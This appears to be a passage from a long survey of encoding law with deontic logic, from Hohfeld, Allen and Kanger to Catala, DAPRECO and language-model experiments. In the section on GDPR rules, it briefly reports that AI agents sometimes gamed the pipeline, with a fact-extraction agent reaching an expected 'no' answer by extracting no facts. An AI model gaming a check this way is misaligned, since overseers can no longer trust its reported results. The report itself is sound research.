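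Defeasible deontic logic avoids the mistake because the permission in section 3 has to come from a rule. Only a court order triggers the rule that permits personal collection, and there is no court order. The prohibition on medical collection therefore still applies, and the program reports a violation.

This result depends on reading the "defence" in section 2 as a remedy for a breach. An encoder who took it for an exception would write a rule that permits personal collection when the collector destroys the information, which would make the medical collection lawful as well. The word "defence" allows either reading, so the encoder has to ask what the drafters meant.

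### LegalRuleML

An organisation that wants to exchange encoded laws might prefer not to commit to one of the many available logics. LegalRuleML is an XML format for exchanging such laws, and researchers have used it for a large encoding of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022) explain in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning* that, by design, the format prescribes no logic for the norms it stores.

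In LegalRuleML, a conditional norm is a "prescriptive statement" with an "if" part and a "then" part, either of which can contain the labels `Obligation`, `Permission` and `Prohibition`. The complaint clause would need one statement for the prohibition and others for the permissions. LegalRuleML has a separate type, the "constitutive statement", for rules that define what counts as what, such as those of the British Nationality Act. The "then" part of a constitutive statement cannot contain a deontic label.

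A file of this kind can stay close to the wording of the statute, but a program cannot draw conclusions from it until someone decides what `Obligation` means. Steen and Fuenmayor built a tool that translates norms into a format for general theorem provers and lets the user select the logic. They demonstrated it with three logics. The choice of logic can change the answers drastically. For example, the SDL translation of Chisholm's four sentences is inconsistent, so it even yields a duty to kill the neighbours. Logics with a two-place obligation operator avoid this.

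Steen and Fuenmayor consider it an advantage that LegalRuleML leaves the interpretation of its labels open, since no single logic has become the standard and each has its own counterexamples. This is useful for researchers comparing logics, but a government that published its statutes in LegalRuleML would also have to specify how to interpret the labels. Otherwise, a regulator and a phone company could load the same file and disagree about whether the company had broken the law.

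## Rights, powers and the limits of "must" and "may"

In 1988, Ronald Lee used the rule that administrators may park in a university car park to illustrate a language built on obligation, permission and prohibition. A program with labels for these three notions can record the rule, but Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, doubts that they are enough. "Administrators may park" could mean only that an administrator who parks does nothing wrong, or also that the gatekeeper has to let her in. If the gatekeeper keeps the barrier down, the administrator has grounds for complaint only on the stronger reading.

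### Hohfeld's distinctions

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew distinctions of this kind in 1913. *Formalizing Hohfeldian Analysis to Clarify the Multiple Senses of 'Legal Right'* (Allen, 1974) quotes his warning against "chameleon-hued words". "Right" is such a word, because lawyers use it for several different relations between people.

Suppose Carl, a decorator, offers to paint Ada's front door for £100, and Ada accepts. Hohfeld's terms come in pairs, called correlatives, which describe one relation from both sides:

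| Ada has a | Carl has a(n) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| claim | duty | Carl must paint the door. |
| no-right | privilege | Carl need not paint the windows. |
| power | liability | Before the contract exists, Ada can create it by accepting Carl's offer. |
| disability | immunity | Ada cannot add the windows to the job without Carl's agreement. |

Claims and privileges concern what people must and may do, whereas powers and immunities concern who can change this. A privilege is the absence of a duty with the opposite content. *Hohfeld's Legal Relations*, an online summary, quotes Hohfeld's example of someone who has not contracted to do certain work and so has a privilege of not doing it.

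Hohfeld's scheme is not entirely regular. Ada's claim that Carl paint the door matches Carl's duty to paint it, but her no-right that he paint the windows matches his privilege of *not* painting them. Sergot credits Stig Kanger, Helle Kanger and Lars Lindahl with noticing such discrepancies. He thinks Hohfeld left many examples and the beginnings of a system, but nothing precise enough to be a formal theory.

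### One sentence with 210 readings

Layman Allen's drafting method of 1957 represented only the connectives between statements, so a phrase such as "the seller may rescind" remained a single unit. He and Charles Saxon later built a language on Hohfeld's terms to open up such phrases. Allen (1998), in *Some Examples of Using the Legal Relations Language in the Legal Domain*, relies mainly on three operators:

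- DUTY: one person has a duty to another to see to it that something is the case.
- POWER: a person can create a certain legal relation by doing something.
- CONDITIONAL: if a condition is met, a certain legal relation comes into being.

A power can create another power, as when Ada appoints an agent who can accept offers for her, so the language has infinitely many legal relations. Allen believes that it can express every possible legal situation, change, rule and argument. Since the late 1950s he has challenged colleagues and students to find a legal situation or change that an early fragment of it cannot express, and he reports that nobody has. Even if the language can express every reading of a rule, the drafter still has to decide which reading is right.

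Allen's main example is a clause on fees in the US Freedom of Information Act. Documents "shall be furnished without any charge", or at a reduced charge, if releasing them serves the public because it would probably do much to help people understand the government's "operations or activities" and does not mainly serve the requester's commercial interest.

Allen finds seven structural questions in this sentence. For example, "if" may or may not mean "only if", and the commercial test may be part of the reason after "because" or a separate condition. The word "shall" has four possible readings. Suppose a journalist meets every condition and the agency still charges the full price:

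| Reading of "shall" | Has the agency broken a duty? |
|---|---|
| The agency furnishes the documents free or at a reduced charge. | No, but the statement is false. |
| The agency must do so. | Yes |
| The agency has the power to do so and must use it. | Yes |
| The agency has the power to do so and may choose whether to use it. | No |

The clause also leaves open what happens when the conditions are not met. Suppose an official waives the fee for a company that wants the documents for commercial reasons. If the agency has no power to waive the fee in such a case, the waiver has no legal effect and the company still owes the money. If the agency has the power but must not use it, the company owes nothing, although the official has broken a rule.

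The seven questions have 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 possible answers, which would make 2,016 combinations if the answers were independent. Many answers depend on others, and Allen counts 210 different interpretations. The program MINT, short for "multiple interpretation", prompts the user to choose an answer to each question, can provide arguments for a choice, and then writes out the resulting rule in full.

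The clause is less unclear than the number 210 suggests. One of the listed readings of "or" requires only that the information contribute to the government's activities, not to the public's understanding of them, and a court is unlikely to take that reading seriously. The same caution applies to the 2,560 structural interpretations that Allen and Saxon (1993), in *A-Hohfeld*, set out for the four-sentence library regulations of Imperial College. But the question about "shall" is real, and a programmer who writes a plain "if" or a plain O answers it without considering it.

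### Listing every position

Allen looked for ambiguities one at a time. Stig Kanger, a Swedish philosopher, had proposed a more systematic method in 1957, and Lars Lindahl extended it twenty years later. The method is to list every complete and consistent description of what people must and may do about some matter. Each description is called a normative position.

Let *p* mean that there is a fence between Ada's garden and Ben's. Either O*p* is true or it isn't, and the same goes for O¬*p*, which gives four combinations:

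1. O*p* and O¬*p*: standard deontic logic (SDL) excludes this by axiom D.
2. O*p* and not O¬*p*: there must be a fence.
3. O¬*p* and not O*p*: there must be no fence.
4. Neither O*p* nor O¬*p*: there may be a fence, and there may be none.

Three positions remain, and exactly one of them holds in any situation. But none of them refers to Ada or Ben. According to Lindahl (2006), Kanger improved on this by combining "it shall be the case that" with "X sees to it that". E(*a*, *p*) means "Ada sees to it that *p*". The theory assumes little about E, except that if Ada sees to it that *p*, then *p* is true. It doesn't matter how she does it or whether she means to.

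Ada can now do one of three things. She can see to it that there is a fence, see to it that there is none, or do neither. Each of these is either permitted or not:

| May she see to it that there is a fence? | May she see to it that there is none? | May she do neither? | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | free to do as she likes |
| yes | no | yes | may provide a fence, but not prevent one |
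| no | yes | yes | may prevent a fence, but not provide one |
| yes | yes | no | must settle the matter one way or the other |
| yes | no | no | must provide a fence |
| no | yes | no | must prevent a fence |
| no | no | yes | must stay out of it |

SDL rules out an eighth row with three noes because it requires at least one course of action to be permitted, so seven positions remain. Kanger had only six, because his method did not distinguish being free to do as one likes from having to settle the matter. Sergot illustrates the difference with a judge who may send a prisoner to prison or see to it that the prisoner does not go there, but must do one or the other.

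Ada and Ben each have seven possible positions, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. If Ada must provide a fence, there must be a fence, so Ben cannot be permitted to prevent one. The same reasoning applies if we swap the two people or the two outcomes. Together, these cases rule out 14 combinations, leaving 35.

The 35 combinations still treat the neighbours separately. A rule might require that at least one of Ada and Ben provide a fence, without requiring it of either one in particular. To cover such rules, Lindahl considered what the two do together. Each has three options, which makes nine pairs, but two of these are impossible because one neighbour would ensure that there is a fence and the other would ensure that there is none. Each of the remaining seven pairs is either permitted or not, and at least one must be permitted, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions.

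If neither neighbour does anything, there may still be a fence, for instance because a previous owner built one. Sergot distinguished this case from the one in which there is no fence, which increases the number of positions for two people from 127 to 255. His general formula for *m* people and *n* matters is 2^(2^((*m*+1)*n*)) − 1, so two neighbours with a fence at the front and another at the back have more than 18 quintillion positions. He concludes that it is pointless to look, as Hohfeld did, for a fixed set of basic relations from which to build all the others.

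### A program that asks the questions

That list is too long for anyone to read through, so in 2001 Sergot published a program that starts with coarse questions and uses the answers to rule out most of the finer ones. He tried it on a version of Lee's car park example with an administrator who has two cars, a disgraced administrator who has lost the right to park, a passer-by and a gatekeeper. For the two administrators alone, about a dozen questions settled the separate parts of the problem, and about a dozen more settled how the parts fit together.

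One of the questions was whether the administrator may park both cars at once. The rules don't cover this, so a designer would have to ask the university. Sergot considers finding such gaps one purpose of the exercise.

The program doesn't need a theorem prover for modal logic, because each position in SDL amounts to a non-empty set of permitted acts, and the program can work with these sets instead of proofs. Herrestad had argued that early expert systems lacked deontic logic because no such theorem prover was available.

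Sergot compares a car park to a computer file, with the cars as data entries and the gatekeeper as the software that controls who may add or delete them. Jones and Sergot had used an earlier version of the method on access to sensitive medical records in a hospital database, where the stated requirements were incomplete and very imprecise. Herrestad and a Dutch colleague, Cees Groendijk, investigated a different use, a logic checker that would work alongside the spell checker when someone drafts a law.

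Herrestad considered even standard deontic logic (SDL) desirable for specifying normative positions, and Sergot calls its faults "relatively benign" for this purpose. The lists of positions contain no rules of the form "if this happens, that is obligatory", so Chisholm's contradiction does not arise, and they are generated without the rule of necessitation. But SDL still excludes conflicts, so no position on the lists would fit a shipowner with two incompatible contracts. The difficulties with conditions also return once a drafter makes positions depend on the facts of a case, as statutes do.

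The results also depend on how one represents action. In *Types of Rights in Interacting Two-Party Systems*, Pace and Schapachnik adapted Kanger's approach for contracts and similar arrangements and arrived at a different list of basic rights. Sergot's car park example shows why the operator E may be too crude for practical rules. Suppose the gatekeeper may stop a banned car from entering but may not remove one already inside. Both acts ensure that the car is not parked there, so E represents them identically. Sergot distinguishes them by adding a way to express what was true before and after an act.

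### Powers and "counts as"

Kanger and Lindahl's positions also leave out powers in Hohfeld's sense. Kanger called one of his basic types "power", but he meant a permission. COHUBICOL defines a legal power as the ability to perform acts that change someone's legal status. People use such powers to make contracts, marry or set up companies, and parliaments use them to pass laws.

Suppose a registrar's employer forbids Sunday weddings, but the ban does not affect whether a marriage is legally valid. One Sunday she marries a couple who meet all the legal conditions. Later, at dinner, a friend jokingly says the same words to another couple.

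| Speaker | May say the words | The words make the couple married |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar on a weekday | yes | yes |
| Registrar on a Sunday | no | yes |
| Friend at dinner | yes | no |

The second-to-last column does not determine the last, so a permission operator cannot represent the registrar's power. The power is not a duty either, since she could have it even if nobody required her to conduct weddings. Sergot takes a similar example from the logician David Makinson, in which someone has the power to marry a couple but neither permission nor a practical opportunity to use it.

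Jones and Sergot proposed in 1996 that such powers rest on rules about what counts as what. Within an institution, a certain kind of act by a designated person, in the right circumstances, counts as creating a new status or relation. In the notation of the earlier programs, with R for the registrar and D for the date:

```
1. married(X, Y)          if declares_married(R, X, Y, D)
                          and registrar(R) and free_to_marry(X, Y).
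2. broke_rule(R)          if declares_married(R, X, Y, D)
                          and registrar(R) and sunday(D).
3. ought(support(X, Y), X) if married(X, Y).
```

Line 1 is a definitional rule, like those on citizenship. Line 2 records a breach that leaves the marriage intact, and line 3 makes a duty depend on the new status. Many statutes combine these kinds of rules, so an encoder who treats the whole text only as definitions or only as duties will misrepresent part of it.

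Jones and Sergot wanted a special logic for "counts as" because an ordinary conditional permits unwanted inferences. In classical logic, if an act guarantees that a couple is married, it also guarantees that they are married or that Ada has returned *Emma*. But it would be bizarre to say that the registrar's words count as bringing that about. Ross's paradox also comes from adding "or" in this way. Governatori and Rotolo later used modal logic to study agency and this kind of power, which they call "institutionalised".

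Leaving out powers can change a program's answers. Section 3(4) of the British Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State extend a time limit in special circumstances. Suppose the Secretary of State extends it for an applicant whose circumstances are ordinary. If special circumstances are a condition of the power to extend, the extension is void and the application is too late. If they are only a condition of the permission to use that power, the applicant benefits, although the Secretary of State has acted wrongly. The Imperial College program treats the extension as valid either way. The programmers could not have determined whether that was correct by replacing "may" with the operator P.

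### To whom Carl owes the duty

Kanger and Lindahl's formula for Carl's duty, O E(*c*, *p*), means that Carl must see to it that the door is painted, but it leaves out that he owes this to Ada. Allen's DUTY has a place for her name, but, as Sergot remarks of a similar proposal, adding a name does not explain what it is to be the person to whom a duty is owed. Markovich (2019) judges in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* that the formalisation of Hohfeld's theory is still unresolved in various ways after a century.

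If Ada pays Carl to paint her mother's door, her mother benefits from the work, but Ada may be the one who can sue if he doesn't do it. Sergot regards the claimant and the beneficiary as separate notions, both worth representing, though neither is easy to define. If Carl owed the duty to whoever has the power to take him to court, he would owe it even to people who bring hopeless or frivolous cases. The definition would have to require some prospect of success, and it is unclear how to express that in logic.

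Lindahl suggested a simpler approach in 1994, in which Carl owes it to Ada that *p* if, necessarily, Carl wrongs Ada when *p* is false. This adapts Anderson's idea of defining obligation through a statement that a violation has occurred, and adds who wronged whom. Sergot thinks the suggestion is promising. A program can use it to distinguish Ada's complaint from her mother's, but a lawyer still has to decide which of them Carl has wronged.

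### Drafters and the Tennessee statutes

All these methods require someone to translate ordinary rules into an unfamiliar notation. *Achieving Fluency in Modernized and Formalized Hohfeld* describes 27 puzzles and games for teaching Allen and Saxon's language, which suggests how much effort it takes to learn. Even experts make mistakes. Lindahl gave the example of John, who may neither bring about nor prevent his neighbour's house being painted white. Sergot objects that John and his neighbour probably have permitted ways to bring this about between them. If so, the logic implies that John may bring it about, and Lindahl's description is wrong.

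Herrestad also doubted that drafters want so much precision. When supporters of a controversial law have to reach a consensus, they may prefer wording that each side can read in its own way. Allen allows for this, since one of his aims is to ensure that any ambiguity left in a rule is deliberate. But a politician who benefits from an ambiguity may not want its possible meanings listed.

Herrestad argued that drafters would not adopt such methods, citing an attempt in Tennessee to use them routinely and by hand, which he said "did not meet with any success". Gray, the law professor who drafted the Tennessee statutes, gives a more favourable account in *How Expert Systems in Legislative Drafting Might Influence the Law*. According to Gray, the state enacted several statutes in Allen's "normalized" form, the first dating from 1981, and some were still in its code in 1996. They deal with matters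 such as when an officer or physician may detain a mentally ill person for examination.

Gray and his colleagues also tested how well people without legal training could apply five statutes to unfamiliar problems. With complex statutes, participants were more accurate using the normalized version than any of four others, including ordinary legislative text. With simpler statutes, they were at least as accurate using the normalized version. So the Tennessee case does not show that normalized statutes are unreadable or impossible to pass. Still, their routine use does not seem to have spread. Gray found no sign of this kind of software in a 1995 survey of how American states drafted their bills.

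The Tennessee statutes used only "if", "if and only if", "and", "or" and "then", and left words like "may" and "shall" as they were, so they did not test Hohfeld's terms or deontic logic. Gray gives the example of another Tennessee provision, under which a hospital can admit a patient only if it has "suitable accommodations", as defined by its board. Gray could not tell whether the board has a duty to adopt a definition or only a privilege to do so. Allen's five connectives do not settle this question, but a drafter who used his later language would have had to choose between duty and privilege.

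## What encoded laws and recent experiments show

In 1995 Gray found no sign that American states were drafting bills with logic software. Governments have since taken up a broader idea, "rules as code": writing legislation, regulations and policies in a form that computers can read and use. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* finds no settled agreement about what this includes. Some officials only add machine-readable labels to an ordinary statute, or use a program to test a draft policy. Others publish code that businesses can build into their own systems, or use such code to deliver public services. Few people in the movement want the most extreme version, in which the code itself is the law and computers enforce it automatically.

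### Laws encoded as calculations

One of Diver's examples is a benefits calculator, whose users may take its answer as legally accurate even when it isn't. Like the Supplementary Benefit program of the 1980s, such a calculator works out whether a person qualifies and for how much.

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021, suits this kind of law. They tried it on French family benefits and found a mistake in the official software along the way. A Catala program consists largely of definitions, each of which can have exceptions. In simplified notation, a library's fines might look like this:

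```
fine = £5
exception, if the borrower is a child:           fine = £1
exception, if someone else reserved the book:    fine = £10
```

If a child keeps a book that someone else has reserved, both exceptions apply, and the program stops with an error unless the encoder has stated which one prevails. The ability to rank exceptions is one of the attractions of defeasible deontic logic, and here the encoder has it in a language with no operators for obligation or permission.

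Like the three-line library program, this one calculates what Ada owes without representing any duty. The calculation is enough for many tax and benefits offices. Diver discusses Catala together with RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which the Dutch tax authority writes rules that a computer can run.

### Two encodings with deontic operators

The best-known large encoding with deontic operators is the DAPRECO knowledge base, which Livio Robaldo and colleagues published in 2020. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes it as containing hundreds of rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most of the rules are written in an extended input/output logic, and the files use the LegalRuleML format. A separate vocabulary defines kinds of data, purposes, and roles such as "controller", the organisation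 that decides why and how to process the data.

The other encoding, which experts wrote by hand, represents parts of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code in defeasible deontic logic. It has 52 rules for the complaints sections, which researchers have studied most closely. These rules cover, for example, when a phone company may close a complaint.

| Encoding | Law covered | Typical question | Known use |
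|---|---|---|---|
| Catala case study (2021) | French family benefits | How much does this family receive? | research; exposed a mistake in official software |
| DAPRECO | GDPR | What must or may this company do with personal data? | reference for other researchers |
| Telecommunications code | handling of complaints | Has the company done what it must? | test material for automatic translation |

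Nguyen and colleagues treat DAPRECO as an authoritative example of correct encoding, but mention no company or regulator that relies on it. Horner and colleagues, who work with the telecommunications code, list tools for compliance and auditing as future work.

Programs that calculate entitlements, including the British pension system of the 1980s, have a better record of use than encodings with deontic operators, such as DAPRECO. This doesn't show that the operators are useless, because the two kinds of encoding are used to answer different questions. Nobody seems to have encoded the same statute both ways and compared the effort and the answers.

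Automated driving could create more demand for encoded duties. Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center explain in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022) that United Nations regulations require developers to demonstrate that their vehicles comply with local traffic rules. They encoded part of the German road traffic act and found it hard to ensure that a rule meant the same in the program as in law. Borges and colleagues write in the preface that how to choose a formal language and how to translate legal text into it are still unsolved problems.

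### The cost of encoding by hand

According to Horner and colleagues, an experienced encoder can encode only four to five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They call the figure anecdotal, though they say it comes from many large projects. They also say that a 2025 experiment by Matteo Cristani and colleagues, *Explainability by design*, confirms it.

A comparison with the 1980s suggests that deontic operators are not the main reason for the slow pace. Fariba Sadri translated about 50 pages of the British Nationality Act into plain logic in two months, or slightly more than a page per working day. The two beginners who encoded the Supplementary Benefit rules without representing obligation were hardly faster. The comparison is rough, because they were inexperienced, used much weaker computers and had to get a program running.

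An experiment on Australia's Copyright Act points to a different source of difficulty. Horner and colleagues report that Witt and colleagues asked three experienced encoders to translate the same provisions into defeasible deontic logic. The encoders first worked alone, then agreed on a list of terms and separately encoded the provisions again.

| Agreement between encoders | Working alone | After agreeing on terms |
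|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

For the complaint clause, one encoder might write `complaint(X), consumer_consents(X)` and another might write `agreed_to_closure(X)`. Both are reasonable, but a program cannot identify them as referring to the same event. Even with shared terms, the encoders wrote rules with the same meaning at most about half the time.

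Since all three used the same logic, their choice of logic can't explain why they disagreed. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have agreed more often in a language without deontic labels. But much of the difficulty clearly lay in deciding what to name and what the provisions meant, and a Prolog programmer has to make the same decisions. Horner and colleagues point out that there may be no correct encoding to compare with, because only a court can give an authoritative interpretation, and courts interpret only the provisions that people dispute.

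### Language models and the telecommunications code

Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They used sections 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the telecommunications code, on handling complaints, divided into 22 short passages. They gave eight models from OpenAI and DeepSeek detailed instructions and three worked examples, and asked them to write rules in defeasible deontic logic. All eight models have since been superseded, so the kinds of mistake they made are now more informative than their scores.

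The researchers judged the output with six questions:

1. Do the rules cover everything in the passage?
2. Is the rule valid in form, and not redundant?
3. Does the passage support what the rule means?
4. Are the deontic labels and negations right?
5. Are the conditions right?
6. Are the names clear, and does the model reuse them where it should?

Question 1 applies to the whole passage and the others to each rule. A rule that fails one question automatically fails all later ones. Each rule's score is the share of questions 2 to 6 that it passes. The passage's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if something is missing.

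Suppose a model writes two rules, one perfect and one with an unnecessary condition. The faulty rule fails questions 5 and 6, so it scores 3/5, and the passage scores (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If the model also left out a duty, the passage scores 0.4. A stricter measure that counts only perfect passages gives 0 in both cases.

Horner and colleagues also compared the models' output with the 52 rules that experts wrote. In the table, precision is the share of a model's rules that fully match an expert's rule in meaning, and recall is the share of the experts' rules that the model matched.

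| Method | Model | Rules written | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one passage at a time | o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| one passage at a time | o4-mini | 51 | 30 | 59% | 58% |
| one passage at a time | DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 31 | 66% | 60% |
| one passage at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| all passages at once | GPT-4o | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| extra training on 44 other passages | GPT-4o | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

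The best version of GPT-4o with extra training improved after one pass through the 44 passages but got worse with further passes. An older system by Dragoni and colleagues, which used fixed parsing rules, had matched two thirds of the experts' rules. That figure is based on a different count of the experts' rules, so the results are not directly comparable.

Precision also understates how well the models did. One clause requires a company to explain its internal priorities if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes or asks for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded only the first condition. Some models also included the second, which the text supports, and this lowered their precision scores.

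The most interesting result for the dispute about deontic logic is that the final methods gave the correct label (obligation, permission or prohibition) to every term that needed one, whereas the older system had labelled 47 of 49 correctly. An early version of the instructions had produced an obligation where the code gives a permission, but the mistake did not recur. Adding deontic labels to this text therefore caused almost no difficulty, but the test was easy because the code usually introduces its duties with "must".

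Most of the remaining mistakes would have been just as harmful in Prolog. Models joined conditions with "and" where the code has "or", or added conditions not in the passage. They also kept inventing names, writing `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days` where the experts always wrote `resolvable15Days`. A rule about one of these does not apply to the others. When the researchers supplied the names from earlier passages, models used them more often but in the wrong places.

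Cross-references caused a similar failure. A company may close a complaint without the customer's consent if it has complied with clause (c), so models wrote a condition meaning "complied with clause (c)". But nothing in their translation of clause (c) could establish this condition, so the program contained a permission that could never apply.

The experiment did not require the models to rank the rules, because few passages needed a ranking. Without one, a program cannot derive that the company may close Ben's complaint once he consents. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether language models can encode exceptions, which are the main reason for using this logic instead of a simpler one.

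### GDPR rules without deontic operators

Nguyen and colleagues also used language models to encode law, but their rules contain no deontic operators. Each rule is a tree of conditions and exceptions. The one for article 20 of the GDPR, which lets people take their data from one company to another, amounts to this:

```
right_to_data_portability if
    person_requests_portability
    and data_is_about_that_person
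    and processing_based_on_consent_or_contract
    and processing_is_automated
  unless it_adversely_affects_others_rights
```

One AI agent drafted a scenario of 200 to 300 words ending in a yes/no question, with a rule tree and a list of facts. A conventional program worked out the answer from the tree and the facts. Four other agents then scored the scenario, the format, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and sent comments to the drafter until the average score exceeded 70.

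In all, 400 samples passed. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning selected the 120 clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were good. Each annotator saw different samples, so the study cannot show how often they would agree.

In one successful case, Sofia asks a fitness app to send her data to a competitor, and the company offers only screenshots and PDF summaries. The program concludes that Sofia has the right to data portability. The expert approved this answer because the company's refusal doesn't affect whether the right exists. But the answer "true" means only that she has the right, which a plain definition can establish. Her complaint to a regulator depends on whether the company had a duty and broke it. To conclude that, the program would need another rule about what the company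 must do and a record of what it did.

The bad cases show how a rule can run correctly and still misrepresent the law:

- An employer called SteelForm hires a health service to examine its workers. The service may lawfully process their medical data, and the program wrongly concluded that SteelForm's personnel department may use the data too.
- In another request for data, the program made proof of identity a condition for having the right. Someone who had not yet proved who she was would therefore have no right at all, when in law the company may only wait before sending the data.
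- A company planned to tick a consent box in advance. The question was about the new design, but the agent took its facts from the old, lawful one.

Writing the permission operator P in front of "SteelForm may process the data" would not have prevented the first mistake. The encoder also has to record who holds the permission and for what purpose, as Hohfeld's approach requires. The mistake about identity comes from confusing a right with the procedure for using it. A language that separates the two would help, though ordinary predicates can also separate them.

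Nguyen and colleagues found that the agents did best when explicit facts triggered a rule, and worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that someone breaks by doing nothing. In the last case, the list of facts may not mention what the company failed to do. If the duty were stored explicitly, the program could at least check for the missing act.

Agents also cheated occasionally. For example, if the expected answer was "no", the agent responsible for extracting facts could produce that answer by extracting none. Such errors would be easy to miss without human checking.

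### How much deontic structure a university's policies contain

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, translated policies of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand into automatic checks on its data. The five documents have 81 pages and 1,663 sentences. A filter looked for words typical of duties and permissions, and a small language model, Mistral 7B, then classified the remaining sentences. This left 443 rules:

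| Type | Number | Share | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 69.5% | 290 |
| Permission | 75 | 16.9% | 49 |
| Prohibition | 60 | 13.5% | 46 |

Overall, Mistral classified 86.9% of the rules correctly, but it mistook 22 of the 75 permissions for obligations. People had trouble with permissions too, and the researchers had to relabel twelve sentences that an annotator had wrongly marked as permissions. A simple statistical classifier trained on the institute's own sentences did better, at 90.3%, but it needed labelled examples.

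Mistral then turned 351 of the 443 rules into formulas with exactly one deontic operator each. For instance, "Students must register before classes begin" becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is a student, then O(*x* registers before classes)". The others were mostly long or badly formatted sentences, and the system translated them directly into checks.

The final checks are written in SHACL, a standard language for testing whether data meet given constraints. An obligation becomes a check that each student's record contains at least one registration of the right kind, and a prohibition becomes a check that the number of forbidden acts is zero. If a check fails, the system reports a violation but keeps the record, as Meyer and colleagues had asked of databases in 1996. A permission produces only an informational note.

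The deontic labels are useful here because they determine which check to run and how serious a failure is. The researchers adopt the axioms of standard deontic logic (SDL), but the checks do not need them because none derives one duty from another. The system also recorded only 12 cases in which one rule overrides another, and the researchers left reasoning with them to future software.

This supports the view that an encoder can represent much of a text with three labels and very little logic, at least for a university's policies. It is weaker evidence about how much deontic structure such texts contain. The filter looked for deontic words, so it would have missed definitions without them, and a format with one operator per formula cannot represent a rule whose condition is itself an obligation.

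Processing all 81 pages took 35 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. A person working at four to five pages a day would need 16 to 20 days, but might make fewer errors.

The method also depended heavily on wording. The classifier's average score across the types, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.37 on 200 clauses from lease contracts, and its score for permissions was 0.04. Leases often grant a permission by stating that the tenant "shall be entitled to" something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of a duty. Susskind's argument from the vocabulary of statutes had the same weakness.

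*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a similar use of deontic labels for traffic rules. A language model first identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule allows it. It then adds facts that the text leaves implicit, such as what a line on the road means for overtaking, and finally writes the rule in Prolog. The deontic analysis helps produce the program, but Prolog itself has no deontic operators. Herrestad had recommended this division of labour in 1996.

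### Changing the logic behind a language model

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) compared logics directly in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. They wrote 103 short arguments, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation meant to connect them. Of these, 47 are typical of medical ethics, and the rest cover everyday reasoning, exceptions, "must" and "may", and similar topics.

A language model translates the argument into a formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the model sees the failed step, revises the explanation and tries again, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues ran this with GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, both now superseded, and with four logics:

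- ordinary predicate logic, with no built-in notion of obligation;
- KD, which is SDL;
- a logic that ranks possible worlds from best to worst;
- Carmo and Jones's logic, which separates ideal from actual obligations.

GPT-4o with the deontic logic KD did best, producing valid explanations in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). KD also needed the fewest revisions. The models made fewer syntax errors with predicate logic but produced fewer valid explanations overall. Predicate logic did best on everyday reasoning, while the deontic logics did better on ethics and on questions about "must" and "may".

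One reason is that in KD whatever is obligatory is automatically permitted, whereas in predicate logic the model has to add this as a premise. The revisions also differed, as in a case where a confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. With predicate logic, GPT-4o revised the explanation by adding an exception for patients who are not competent to decide. With KD, it added that if the reason against treatment fails, one ought to treat, which is the step the proof needed to connect the reasons to the duty.

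This is the best experimental evidence that deontic operators can be worth using. The choice of logic affected how often these models could complete a proof, and the simplest deontic logic did better than two more elaborate ones. But the models could add premises until a proof worked, so a valid explanation is not necessarily correct. The test also checks only whether a logic proves the intended conclusion, not whether it proves unwanted ones as well. That matters for Carmo and Jones's logic in particular, because Kjos-Hanssen derived excessive duties from some versions of it.

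The comparison does not show that a benefits office should replace its rules with KD, because none of the 103 cases was a statute and the comparison did not include a defeasible logic or a logic program with simple labels.

### Reasoning about "must" and "may" without a separate logic

A language model might be able to apply a statute directly, without formal encoding. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested how reliably models draw simple inferences about obligation and permission, compared with epistemic inferences, which concern what is certain or possible given what someone knows. The two kinds often have the same form, with "obligatory" corresponding to "certain" and "permitted" to "possible".

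One task had a single premise per problem, with 640 problems about norms and 480 about knowledge. The other had two premises per problem, with 480 problems of each kind. For example, given "All first-year students must submit a paper" and "Bob is not a first-year student", the correct answer is that nothing follows about whether Bob must submit a paper. Some sentences agreed with common sense, some contradicted it, and some used invented words.

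Five models took part. These are the results for GPT-4o, the best of them on norms:

| Task | Norms, no examples | Norms, with examples | Knowledge, no examples | Knowledge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One premise | 84% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Two premises | 78% | 92% | 63% | 84% |

Neither kind of reasoning had a general advantage. Without examples, GPT-4o was better at reasoning about knowledge when there was one premise and about norms when there were two. It also handled two logically equivalent inferences inconsistently. It always inferred "not obligatory" from "not permitted", but inferred "permitted" from "obligatory" in only 57% of cases.

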